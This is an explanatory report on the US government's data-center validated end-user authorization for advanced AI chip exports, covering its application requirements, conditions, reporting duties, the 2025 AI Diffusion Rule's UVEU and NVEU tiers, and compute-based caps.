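# Data-center validated end-user authorizations: conditional access to US AI chips

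## What is a data-center validated end-user authorization?

A data-center validated end-user authorization (Data Center VEU) was a standing approval from the US government that let a named data center abroad receive advanced AI chips and related equipment without a separate export license for each order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on chips, created it on 2 October 2024 by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In return, the company that ran the data center and held the chips (the operator) accepted conditions on security, its customers, and inspection by US officials.

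BIS removed the authorization in a rule effective 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also put a worldwide license requirement on chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

The program lasted about two years. Export controls mostly govern where a chip goes, but an operator that wanted this approval also had to make promises about the chips' computing power after delivery, when customers renting that power might be using it to train AI models. Such promises could perhaps support a rule on training itself that applies to every customer, or they could only limit who the customers may be. Which is true depends on details, starting with how the ordinary export license works.

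### Licenses and standing authorizations

Each entry on the BIS Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows which destinations require a license. Suppose that in 2024 a data center in Abu Dhabi ordered AI servers from an American company. The company would look up the servers' ECCN, find that exporting them to the United Arab Emirates required a license, and apply to BIS with the names of the parties, the items, the quantity and the intended use. BIS and other departments would then judge the application under a review policy in the EAR. A presumption of approval means that reviewers grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse it, a presumption of denial means the reverse, and case-by-case review starts with neither presumption.

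The review policy can matter more than the license requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement for Chinese buyers of certain chips and changed only how BIS would judge their applications. Chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

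A license covers the transaction in the application, so a data center that grows in stages needs one license after another. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let any exporter ship without applying if the shipment fits the terms. A validated end-user authorization lies between the two. Officials vet a recipient, much as they would for a license, and exporters can then ship to that recipient without applying for a license each time. BIS's press release for the new program, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), called the authorization a "license exception". The term is accurate about the shipping but misleading about the vetting, since no data center could qualify until the government had approved it by name.

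The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and chaired by Commerce, decided whether to approve a data center. An exporter or the data center could make the request. If the committee approved it, BIS sent a letter stating the permitted items and any conditions, and added the company and its approved locations to a public list in the EAR. Under *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the rule that created the program, a refusal triggered no new license requirement, and the company could still apply for ordinary licenses. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval at any time.

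### The chips, and how BIS measures them

The two most relevant entries on the control list are ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips, and ECCN 4A090, which covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain them. Several other entries have ".z" paragraphs for products that contain a controlled chip but would fall under a different heading, such as certain servers and networking equipment.

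BIS decides whether a chip is advanced mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). The EAR define TPP as twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations that the chip can perform in a second, counted in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that neural networks repeat more than any other. For Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip on sale since 2022, the calculation goes as follows:

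1. Nvidia's specifications give about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second on dense matrices, where the chip cannot save time by skipping zeros.
2. That figure counts each multiplication and each addition separately, so it corresponds to about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second.
3. TPP is then 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers the chip performs half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for sparse matrices, which the EAR definition excludes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an independent estimate that agrees with this arithmetic, equating 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

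The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in ECCN 3A090, which is 4,800. Under a second test, the same paragraph also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. BIS added the second test in 2023 to replace one based on how fast chips exchange data with each other.

The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of the individual chips' TPPs, which the EAR call aggregate TPP. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP measures speed, while training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. A small cluster that runs for months can reach the same total as a large one that runs for weeks, so a cap on the TPP that an operator may hold or rent out does not by itself cap the size of a training run.

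### Which countries needed a license

The first controls on these chips, in October 2022, dealt mainly with China and Macau. A year later, BIS (2023) issued an interim final rule, effective 17 November 2023, that extended them to three of its country groups: D:1 (countries that raise national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). The rule excluded any country that was also in group A:5 or A:6, which contain allies and close partners. Israel, for example, is in D:4 but was not covered because it is also in A:6.

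Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 covered countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt and Vietnam among the newly added ones. BIS added countries because of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to an unauthorized user or use, after seeing Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries.

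BIS presumed it would deny license applications for Macau and the countries in group D:5 (together the "restricted countries"). Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). For other destinations that required a license, BIS presumed approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in a restricted country. A Saudi company building a data center in Riyadh could therefore expect a license, but a Chinese company's subsidiary building there could not count on one.

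This kind of rule is a headquarters test because it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, and it also applies outside the 43 countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance that the license requirement holds for such companies in every destination outside the United States. For example, a Chinese company's data center in Germany needs a license for its chips, while a German company's data center there did not need one under the 2023 rule, absent some other restriction.

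### The older program for China and India

BIS created the validated end-user authorization in 2007, 17 years before applying it to data centers. In *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), a rule of 19 June, BIS described two competing aims, increasing American companies' sales to civilian buyers in China and keeping those sales from strengthening the Chinese military. The authorization let exporters send specified goods without individual licenses to companies that had shown, among other things, a record of purely civil activity. BIS added India as an eligible country in October 2007 and published its first list of approved end users in China on 19 October.

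Crowell & Moring's early assessment, *BIS Issues Final Rule on China Exports*, noted that a company could join only if every department on the review committee agreed, and that BIS was promoting this "trusted customer" approach as a model for export controls in general. The firm thought the approach's future would depend on whether companies found it more useful than licenses. Use stayed concentrated in the chip industry. The list in force in October 2024 included the Chinese operations of Advanced Micro Devices and of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production equipment, as well as Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a Chinese maker of such equipment.

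These companies mostly used the goods in their own plants and laboratories. In a data center that rents out its machines, the government approves the operator as the "end user," but the operator's customers decide what the chips compute. Those customers may be in another country and never touch the hardware, which export lawyers call remote access. Approving the recipient therefore gives the government much less information about use than it did with a chip plant, and any assurance about use has to come through the operator.

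### Why BIS extended the program to data centers

After the 2023 expansion, a company planning a large data center in the Gulf could in principle get licenses for the chips, but had to apply order by order. BIS made its case for a standing approval in the October 2024 rule. It argued that advanced chips could help adversaries build weapons, plan military operations and run mass surveillance, but could also support remote medical care and teaching in places short of doctors and teachers. BIS concluded that operators in some countries where exporters needed a license could house the chips in "highly trusted environments", and that the benefits of letting them do so were significant. An operator would meet strict requirements once, at the start, and in exchange get faster, more predictable deliveries. Without that benefit, operators would have had little reason to accept the conditions.

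Data Center VEU was useful only where a license was required. It covered any destination for which the EAR required a license for 3A090 and 4A090 items, except those in group D:5. Sites in China were therefore ineligible. A French operator in Paris had no use for the authorization because it faced no license requirement. CNA reported on 30 September 2024 that a US official expected applications mostly from countries subject to the requirement, such as those in the Middle East. BIS assumed only ten applications in its paperwork estimate for the rule.

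BIS kept both versions in the same section of the EAR, with the same review committee and public list. It renamed the old one "General VEU", and the overlap has caused confusion since.

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | China and India | Countries for which these chips needed a license, except group D:5 |
| Approved party | A company that uses the goods at its own sites | An operator of specific data centers, often with outside customers |
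| Permitted use | Civil only in China; civil or military in India | No use that part 744 of the EAR prohibits |
| Movement within the country | Allowed between approved parties | Allowed only between the same operator's approved sites |

Part 744, which restricts weapons-related and other sensitive uses, applied to General VEU as well.

News reports about the "end of VEU" in 2025 concerned the General branch. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September and effective on 31 December, removed Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China) from the list. All three had approvals that eased the supply of manufacturing equipment to chip factories. BIS had removed three other entities in December 2024, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024) reported in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls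 on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Neither step changed the rules for data centers. Samsung and SK hynix later received annual licenses in place of their open-ended approvals, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), though this is a vendor's blog post and so weak evidence.

### Rules about users and rules about uses

Some conditions on a data center restrict who may use its chips. They can bar customers headquartered in China, for example, or anyone working for a company on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. An operator can often enforce these conditions when a customer signs up, through know-your-customer checks on its identity, owners and stated purpose. Other conditions restrict what anyone does with the chips, such as designing a missile or training a model with more than a set amount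 of compute. Enforcing these requires knowing what is happening on the machines.

In 2007, BIS had put both kinds of rule in one document. Alongside the authorization for trusted Chinese buyers, which was about users, it introduced a control on "military end-use". Exporters had to apply for a license to send China certain goods that otherwise needed none if they knew the buyer would use them for military purposes. Companies objected that the definition of the forbidden use was vague and that sellers, especially those who sold through distributors, often did not know what became of their products. Both objections would come up again with any rule on training runs. BIS tightened the definition and cut the list of covered entries from 47 to 31, but it kept its usual standard of knowledge, although some companies wanted liability limited to cases of actual, positive knowledge.

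A rule about use can still depend on nationality. The 2007 control applied only to exports to China, and the rules in the table above forbid military use by approved companies in China but permit it by those in India. Nationality-neutral rules are a narrower category, triggered by an activity regardless of the customer's country. A requirement that operators report every training run above a given size would be nationality-neutral if it covered all customers, but not if it covered only Chinese ones.

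Real conditions often mix the two. In October 2024, BIS gave examples of what it might require, including a promise not to provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". The threshold limits the amount of computing, but the operator must know who the customer is to apply it, because a customer from elsewhere could rent any amount without breaking the promise.

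## What did an operator have to show and promise under the October 2024 rule?

Suppose an Omani company in late 2024 rents out computing power from a data center near Muscat and is building another in Salalah. It wants 8,000 H100s for the two sites, delivered over eighteen months. Its customers include a hospital group, several software firms and a start-up in Singapore. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) lists Oman among the eligible countries, so the company can apply for Data Center VEU authorization.

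### The application

The company applies by writing to BIS in Washington, using the procedure for requesting an advisory opinion on how the EAR apply to a planned transaction. The October 2024 rule set out the required contents in Supplement No. 8 to part 748 of the EAR. The company gives the street address of each site, its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, any ties to government or military organizations, and a list of the items it wants, with their ECCNs, technical specifications and intended uses. Besides chips, the list can include any software or equipment on the Commerce Control List that requires a license for Oman and that a data center needs, except military items in the "600 series" and items that BIS controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

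Someone with authority to bind the company then signs a statement on its letterhead. The signatory acknowledges that the EAR prohibit diversion and promises that the company will use the items only for authorized purposes, keep the required records and let US officials inspect its sites.

BIS treated everything in a request as a "continuing representation", so the company had to report any material change promptly, even while waiting for a decision. If a Chinese fund bought a large stake in the Omani company, for example, the company had to tell BIS promptly instead of waiting for its next regular report.

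A data center also had to supply information that BIS did not ask of General VEU applicants:

| What the operator described | What BIS could do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Why it needed the controlled items | Question an order too large for the stated business |
| Ties to companies on the Entity List or Military End-User List | Find a restricted party among the owners or partners |
| Physical and logical security at each site | Judge how easily someone could steal chips or break into the systems |
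| Staff access, both physical and logical | See which employees could reach the chips or control them |
| Current and potential customers | Check names and raise objections before approval |
| Network design and service providers | Find outside companies with a route into the systems |
| Supply-chain risk plan | Keep out suppliers and equipment that it distrusted |
| Export-control training and compliance procedures | Judge whether staff would recognize a violation |

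Logical security is control over access through software and networks, such as passwords, permissions and network separation. It matters as much as locks and guards in a data center, because an intruder can use a chip without entering the building.

The operator also had to summarize its information-security plan, covering cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, personnel vetting, and how it would detect, investigate and report incidents. A cloud provider had to add its "baseline cloud configuration", the default settings every customer's environment starts with, and its process for managing the identities and access rights of customers, whom the rule calls tenants. With this information BIS could see whether the Omani company would know which customer was using which machines, and whether one customer could get into another's systems.

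The security plan also had to contain a "technology control plan" stating how much computing power each end use would need. Such plans usually describe how a company keeps controlled technology away from unauthorized people, but BIS also wanted quantities. The Omani company might say that it needed 4,000 H100s for customers who train models, 3,000 for customers who run finished models, and 1,000 for the hospital group. BIS could compare those figures with the size of the order and later with the company's reports, and would have reason to question the company if 6,000 chips were being used for training.

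BIS did not define the end uses or choose a unit for measuring compute. An operator could divide its business into training and running models, or into health care, finance and research, or into public and private customers. It could measure compute in chips, in TPP or in hours of use. As a result, two operators with identical businesses could honestly submit plans that officials could not compare, and an operator that wanted to reveal little could use broad categories.

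### Customers, suppliers and unclear wording

The customer list was the most intrusive requirement for cloud companies, because most treat their customers' names as trade secrets. BIS let an operator omit the list only if there was a "legal prohibition" or "other such exceptional circumstances", and gave no examples of either. A bank-secrecy law might qualify, but a confidentiality clause in an ordinary contract seems less likely to.

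BIS did not explain what it meant by "potential" customers either. For an operator that builds a data center for three large clients, they are the companies it is negotiating with, but for one that lets anyone open an account on its website, they could be almost anybody. It was also unclear whether an operator had to report each new customer at once as a material change. The half-yearly reports already included a customer list, which suggests that routine sign-ups could wait for the next one.

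On some other points BIS wrote one thing in the preamble, the explanation that comes before a rule, and another in the text that went into the EAR:

- In the preamble, operators had to disclose ties to parties on several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists as well as the two Commerce lists. The EAR text mentioned only the Commerce lists.
- In the preamble, a cybersecurity plan had to cover compliance with relevant standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. The EAR text required only a "cybersecurity plan".
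- In the preamble, the supply-chain plan had to exclude "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors". The EAR text required a plan that kept out all Chinese-origin equipment and all Chinese vendors.

The difference over supply chains could be expensive. Cables, fans and power supplies often come from China, and US rules prohibit few of them. The preamble's wording would let the Omani company buy them, but the wording in the EAR apparently would not. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported the preamble's version, while King & Spalding told clients that the plan should keep out Chinese equipment and vendors. The EAR text is binding, though a careful applicant would probably have tried to satisfy both.

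### The host government and the committee

BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that reviewers would consider whether the host country had given the US government assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. It added that an applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to provide these assurances. The Omani company would therefore have had to persuade its government to open talks with Washington.

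It is unclear whether the rule required assurances from the host government. King & Spalding read them as compulsory, but BIS wrote in its press release only that the program "may include" them, and the list of review factors in the EAR did not include them. That list did include the country's own export controls and its support for multilateral export-control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS added that assurances between governments might also cover these matters. It did not say what a government should promise about a private data center.

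The rule involved host governments because a company's promise binds only that company, while a government can also police smuggling, control reexports and decide whether American inspectors may work in the country. US officials have no power of their own to enter buildings abroad. Freifeld, in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*, reported for Reuters that officials in Washington were increasingly worried that China could obtain American chips through the Middle East. Much of the concern was about G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with historic ties to China. G42 said in February 2024 that it had divested from China and was accepting US constraints in order to work with American companies.

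The End-User Review Committee then reviewed the application. Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the section of the EAR that governed the program, the committee also considered the operator's record of "exclusive engagement in appropriate end-use activities", its past compliance with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its technology roadmap, and its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources. The committee could also decide that officials should visit before approval. A company building its first data center would have no record of appropriate use to show, and BIS did not say what it would accept instead.

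The procedure came from the older program. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee had 30 calendar days to decide after all the departments received the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. Because the application had so many open-ended questions, the process could take much longer than 30 days. Approval had to be unanimous, so the Department of Energy, for example, could hold up an application that the other three departments supported. A department that disagreed with the result could appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which also hears disputes between departments over licenses. The government could also nominate a data center, which was free to decline.

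### The approval letter and its conditions

BIS said that it would tailor the conditions in each approval letter to the national-security and foreign-policy risks of the case, and gave five examples in the preamble. An operator might have to:

- secure its sites and its computer systems to a required level;
- deny access to anyone employed by "entities and/or countries of concern";
- deny access to anyone who works for, or represents, a company on the Entity List;
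- make sure that US officials could inspect the site to check that it was meeting its conditions;
- not provide computing power "above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern".

The security condition would protect the chips from theft and the systems from intrusion. The conditions on access would keep certain people out, and inspection would let BIS check whether the operator was keeping its promises. Only the condition on computing power dealt directly with how much an operator could sell.

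The words "access" and "provide" leave it unclear how these examples fit together. If "access" included renting chips over the internet, an operator that accepted all five conditions could not serve a customer of concern at all, and a threshold on how much computing power that customer could buy would be pointless. "Access" may therefore have meant entering the building or controlling the systems, with the threshold covering sales of computing power. Or BIS may have intended to choose between the conditions, since it joined them with "and/or". The interpretation could determine whether the Omani company was allowed to rent ten chips to a Chinese customer.

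BIS did not define an entity or country of concern. If a Chinese parent owned an operator's customer in Singapore, the ultimate parent would decide the matter under the headquarters test that BIS used elsewhere in the EAR. But if a Chinese fund held 30 percent of the customer and a Singaporean founder held the rest, the operator could not tell from the preamble whether it was a customer of concern. The rule set no ownership threshold and did not refer to another rule that had one.

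BIS would also have had to choose what the threshold measured, and the operator's duties would depend on that choice. Renting 100 H100s for a year uses 876,000 chip-hours, while renting 1,000 for thirty days uses 720,000. Only the 1,000-chip rental would exceed a limit of 500 chips at any one time, and the operator could check that when it signed the contract. Only the year-long rental would exceed a limit of 800,000 chip-hours a year, and the operator would need to track total use to enforce it. If the limit applied to a single training run, the operator would also have to know which jobs belonged to the same run. If it covered a customer's whole corporate group, the operator would have to find out which of its accounts had the same owner.

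The letter could settle these questions for one operator, but the public might never see the answers. The public list in the EAR gave each approved company's name, country, eligible items and locations, but it had no column for conditions. Two approved operators in the same city could therefore have different limits, and neither customers nor competitors could tell from the list.

### From approval to delivery

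The company could receive chips once it appeared on the list. Before its first shipment, each exporter had to obtain a certification from the company about how it would use the items and comply with the program. The exporter had to keep this document, generally for five years under BIS's *Period of retention*, counted from the latest of several events that include the export itself and any known reexport or diversion. A supplier then held the company's written promise, and BIS could reach that supplier more easily than a company in Oman.

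The exporter then had to tell the operator in writing which items it was shipping under the authorization, with their ECCNs. The two could agree in advance to cover several shipments in one notice. The notices helped distinguish machines that had come in under the authorization from any other equipment in the data center that was bought under an ordinary license or needed no license.

American companies often ship servers from factories and warehouses in other countries. A distributor that sent H100 servers from Singapore to Oman would have been a reexporter, and would have had to report to BIS every six months the name and address of the data center, the destination, and the quantity, value and ECCNs of the goods. Paul, Weiss' *US Government Eases Export Control Restrictions for AI Chips* describes these reports as annual, but only General VEU reports were annual under the EAR text.

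### Limits on moving and using the chips

The operator could use the chips only at its own facility in the authorized country. It could not reexport them to another country unless BIS specifically authorized it. Each approval covered only one country, so the Omani company could not use its approval to equip a site in Qatar.

BIS also restricted transfers inside Oman. Its *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer as a change in who uses an item, or in what it is used for, while the item stays in one country. BIS allowed transfers only between an operator's own approved sites, so the Omani company could move servers from Muscat to Salalah if its approval listed both addresses. It needed separate authorization to sell old servers to a university in Muscat or give them to a sister company. These limits let BIS stop a common kind of diversion, in which a respectable buyer takes delivery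 and the goods are then resold several times.

The operator could still rent out the chips, since they stayed in its racks. It had to report its customers to BIS, but BIS did not have to approve each one.

The rule banned activities described in part 744 of the EAR, including work on nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, whoever the customer was. Part 744 also restricts dealings with listed companies. If a customer used rented chips to design a missile, the prohibited activity would take place on the operator's machines. BIS generally defines "knowledge" in the EAR to include having reason to know, so an operator could not protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. But BIS did not say how closely an operator had to watch its customers' work.

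### Half-yearly reports and inspections

The Omani company then had to report to BIS twice a year, by 15 July for the first half of the year and by 15 January for the second. Each report included, "as appropriate":

- a record of the current inventory of items received under the program;
- the dates on which items arrived, and who received them;
- a description of how "current compute is being utilized";
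- a list of current customers "with a description of their utilization".

BIS could check the inventory against other evidence. If reexporters had reported sending 8,000 chips to Oman and the operator listed 7,400, officials would know that 600 were missing from the operator's list and could visit to count the chips. An operator that wanted to hide a diversion would have to falsify its own report and explain the difference to an inspector.

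Officials could compare the customer list with the one in the application and with the Entity List, and could ask about a company that had suddenly become the largest user. BIS did not limit the list to companies from restricted countries, so officials could do this for every customer, including a French company renting 2,000 chips.

BIS left the descriptions of use almost entirely to the operator. It did not ask for the number of chips or chip-hours per customer, and it did not list categories such as training or running a model. "Machine-learning research" might have been an adequate description of the start-up's work. But BIS wrote in the preamble that authorizations would specify what each report had to include, so the approval letter could have required more detail than the EAR did.

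The reports also came too late for officials to interrupt a particular job, though they could help officials notice a pattern and ask questions. A customer that began a large job on 1 January would first appear in a report due on 15 July, 195 days later. By then the job could be over and the results moved to another continent. Each report was supposed to cover the full six months, but BIS required a list of "current" customers, so a customer that rented 3,000 chips in February and left in May might not appear at all.

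Officials could learn more during on-site reviews. The operator had agreed to these in its signed statement, and BIS could repeat the obligation as a condition in the approval letter. The EAR provided for periodic reviews of records and required the operator to show them to BIS on request, including at the operator's premises. An inspector in Salalah could count servers, compare serial numbers with exporters' notices, test whether the security measures matched the application, and ask for the evidence behind the operator's account of its customers.

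The contents of that evidence would depend on the operator's logging and monitoring plan. BIS required a plan but did not say which events the operator should log or how long it should keep the logs. The five-year rule covers records that the EAR require, and neither the rule nor the supplement named logs of customers' work among them. BIS also did not say how often it would visit, how much notice it would give, or whether inspectors could look at a customer's code and data. An operator that logged only logins and hours could show who had used its chips and for how long. If it also recorded how many chips worked together on each job, it could say much more about what a customer had been doing.

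### How the obligations could end

A majority of the review committee could remove an operator or some of its eligible items, so the government could withdraw an approval more easily than grant one. Losing approval would stop future shipments under the authorization, but the chips already in Muscat and Salalah would stay there because the EAR section did not require their return. In a project delivered over eighteen months, BIS's leverage would therefore shrink with each shipment.

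The conditions could also lapse without any vote. Under a provision that BIS carried over from General VEU, the conditions on an item stopped binding the operator once the item no longer needed a license for the operator's country or became eligible for a license exception. BIS could still inspect the old records and pursue earlier violations. The provision suits a condition on one machine in a factory, such as a limit on where it may be located, but a promise about all of a data center's customers is not obviously tied to any particular item. BIS did not say whether such a promise would still bind the operator.

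## What did the January 2025 rule add?

In October 2024, BIS left the terms of each Data Center VEU approval to a letter that the public might never see. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, split Data Center VEU into two kinds and published 19 paragraphs of standard conditions for operators that wanted either. The rule also extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to every country and limited how many chips most countries could import. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

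### Three groups of countries

BIS did not intend to review every order from Toronto as closely as one from Muscat, so it sorted destinations into three groups.

The favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served American interests. A company based in one of these places could import the chips into any of them without a license once it had signed a certification about the chips' use.

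BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for the restricted countries. The remaining countries formed a middle group of about 120, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states.

The Omani company from the previous section wants 8,000 H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of about 127 million. Under the new rule it had three ways to get chips:

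- **A license exception for small orders.** A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year directly from exporters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the White House equated this to about 1,700 advanced chips.
- **An ordinary license.** BIS presumed approval until the chips licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse further applications. The cap covered the whole period to the end of 2027.
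- **A Data Center VEU authorization**, which did not count against the country's cap.

The order would have used 16 percent of Oman's cap, so the company could have bought all its chips under ordinary licenses. It would have needed the authorization only if it planned to grow much larger, or if other buyers had used up the cap first. BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if that country's government promised to protect the chips, but BIS listed no such country when it published the rule.

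BIS gave several reasons for controlling chip exports to countries other than China. It cited press and other public reports, which it considered credible, that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was necessary. It also saw some risk of theft or diversion in any export, even to a trusted buyer in an allied country, and thought the risk was greatest for the largest and most advanced models. But it wanted American companies to be able to build abroad and buyers in the middle group to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". BIS meant the caps partly to push operators toward the authorization and its security conditions.

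### Universal and National end users

BIS called the two new kinds of authorization Universal Validated End User (UVEU) and National Validated End User (NVEU).

| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in a favored country, or with an ultimate parent there | Companies based anywhere except a restricted country |
| Where they could build | Any country that was not restricted, under one authorization | One country for each authorization |
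| Limit on chips | A share of the company's own total | A fixed amount of TPP for each company in each country |
| Opening another site | Notice to BIS 180 days before the first shipment | A separate authorization if the site was in another country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required in the application and in half-yearly reports |
| Extra conditions | None beyond the published standard at approval | Possible, depending on the country's risks |

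In many data centers, one company owns the chips, another operates them and a third guards the building. BIS also required the owner to submit the application and name the other companies. A separate operator needed its own authorization, so an Omani company running an investment fund's servers, for example, could not rely on the fund's approval.

An NVEU's approval also depended on its host government, but BIS again wrote two versions of the requirement. Under the section of the EAR that governs the program, officials "may" seek assurances between governments before they approve an NVEU. Under the new standard, an NVEU was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke its status if either government withdrew. The second version gave Oman's government, or Washington, a way to end the company's approval for reasons unrelated to the company.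 A UVEU could lose its right to operate in a country in the same way, though BIS did not require an arrangement to approve it.

### How many chips each could install

BIS limited the total TPP that an NVEU could have installed in a country at any time and raised the limit in steps. The last column converts TPP into H100s at 15,832 TPP per H100.

| Period | Limit for one company in one country (TPP) | H100s, approximately |
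|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

By 2027 one NVEU could have installed more than six times as much computing power as the cap for all ordinary licenses in its country. BIS estimated how large a cluster companies would need to train the most advanced models, then set NVEU limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind that size. But it applied them to each company separately and allowed several NVEUs in one country. A customer that rented from two of them could in principle use more computing power than either was allowed to install.

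A UVEU's limits depended on its size. It could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. The total included chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries. For a French cloud company with 1 billion TPP, or about 63,000 H100s, the limits work out as follows:

1. It could install up to 250 million TPP outside the favored countries, about 15,800 H100s.
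2. It could install up to 70 million TPP in any one of those countries, about 4,400 H100s.
3. To use its full 250 million, it would have to build in at least four of them, because three would hold only 210 million.

If the French company wanted to match the Omani company's 8,000 H100s in Oman, it would need a total of about 1.8 billion TPP, or 114,000 H100s.

A company based in the United States had the same two limits and also could not install more than 50 percent of its computing power abroad. A company with 1 billion TPP would have to keep at least 500 million in the United States. If it placed the full 250 million it was allowed in the middle group, it could put up to another 250 million in favored countries such as Japan or Norway.

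SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a UVEU could put 7 percent of its computing power in international data centers, but the 7 percent limit applied separately to each country outside the favored group. The summary in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could be read the same way. The White House also said that 7 percent would probably come to hundreds of thousands of chips. That is true only of a very large company, since 7 percent equals 200,000 chips only if the company has about 2.9 million.

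For a single large site, NVEU status allowed far more chips. A UVEU could match the 2027 limit for NVEUs in one country only if it owned more than 4.5 million H100s. Companies from favored countries could also apply for NVEU status, "with certain limitations" that BIS did not explain, so a French company planning one big data center in Oman might have preferred it. The advantage of UVEU status was that a company could build in many countries with one approval.

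### The published standard

The conditions are in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which was still in the regulations in late August 2026. Two of its paragraphs limited where companies could train the largest models and store their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The others dealt with the operator and its equipment, buildings and staff.

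**Ownership and outside ties.** An operator was not allowed to have ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", as defined elsewhere in the EAR. The ban included research agreements and joint activities, and it applied to the operator's parents, subsidiaries and employees acting in their jobs. Foreign operators also had to follow the US rules that restrict American investment in Chinese chip, quantum-computing and AI companies. Operators had to tell BIS about every joint venture with a company based in a restricted country.

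In January 2025, BIS became much stricter about who owned the operator. The operator had to report any stake held by an investor from a restricted country, and any debt owed to one. Stakes were exempt only if they were worth less than 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, and the company's shares traded mainly in favored countries. For a listed operator worth $10 billion, the limit was therefore $1 million, or 0.01 percent of the company. BIS still did not explain what an operator should do about a customer partly owned by a Chinese fund, which the October 2024 rule had also left unclear.

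A stake could be unacceptable even if the operator reported it, because BIS also required operators to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence connected to a restricted country. It borrowed this test from the program for US contractors that handle classified information. Officials would consider the operator's finances, its managers' links abroad, its enforcement record and "any other factor" that showed foreign influence. No ownership percentage would automatically qualify or disqualify an operator.

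**Chinese equipment.** BIS narrowed the 2024 requirement, which had apparently barred even Chinese cables and fans, so the Omani company could buy fans from any country. An operator now had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment made by companies based in restricted countries. It also had to avoid equipment and services, such as Huawei and ZTE products, on a list kept by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator.

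The rule barred operators from transferring chips to a company based or located in a restricted country, or to a person "of any nationality" who worked for a listed party or a restricted country's government. A UVEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could require a license for the move or add conditions.

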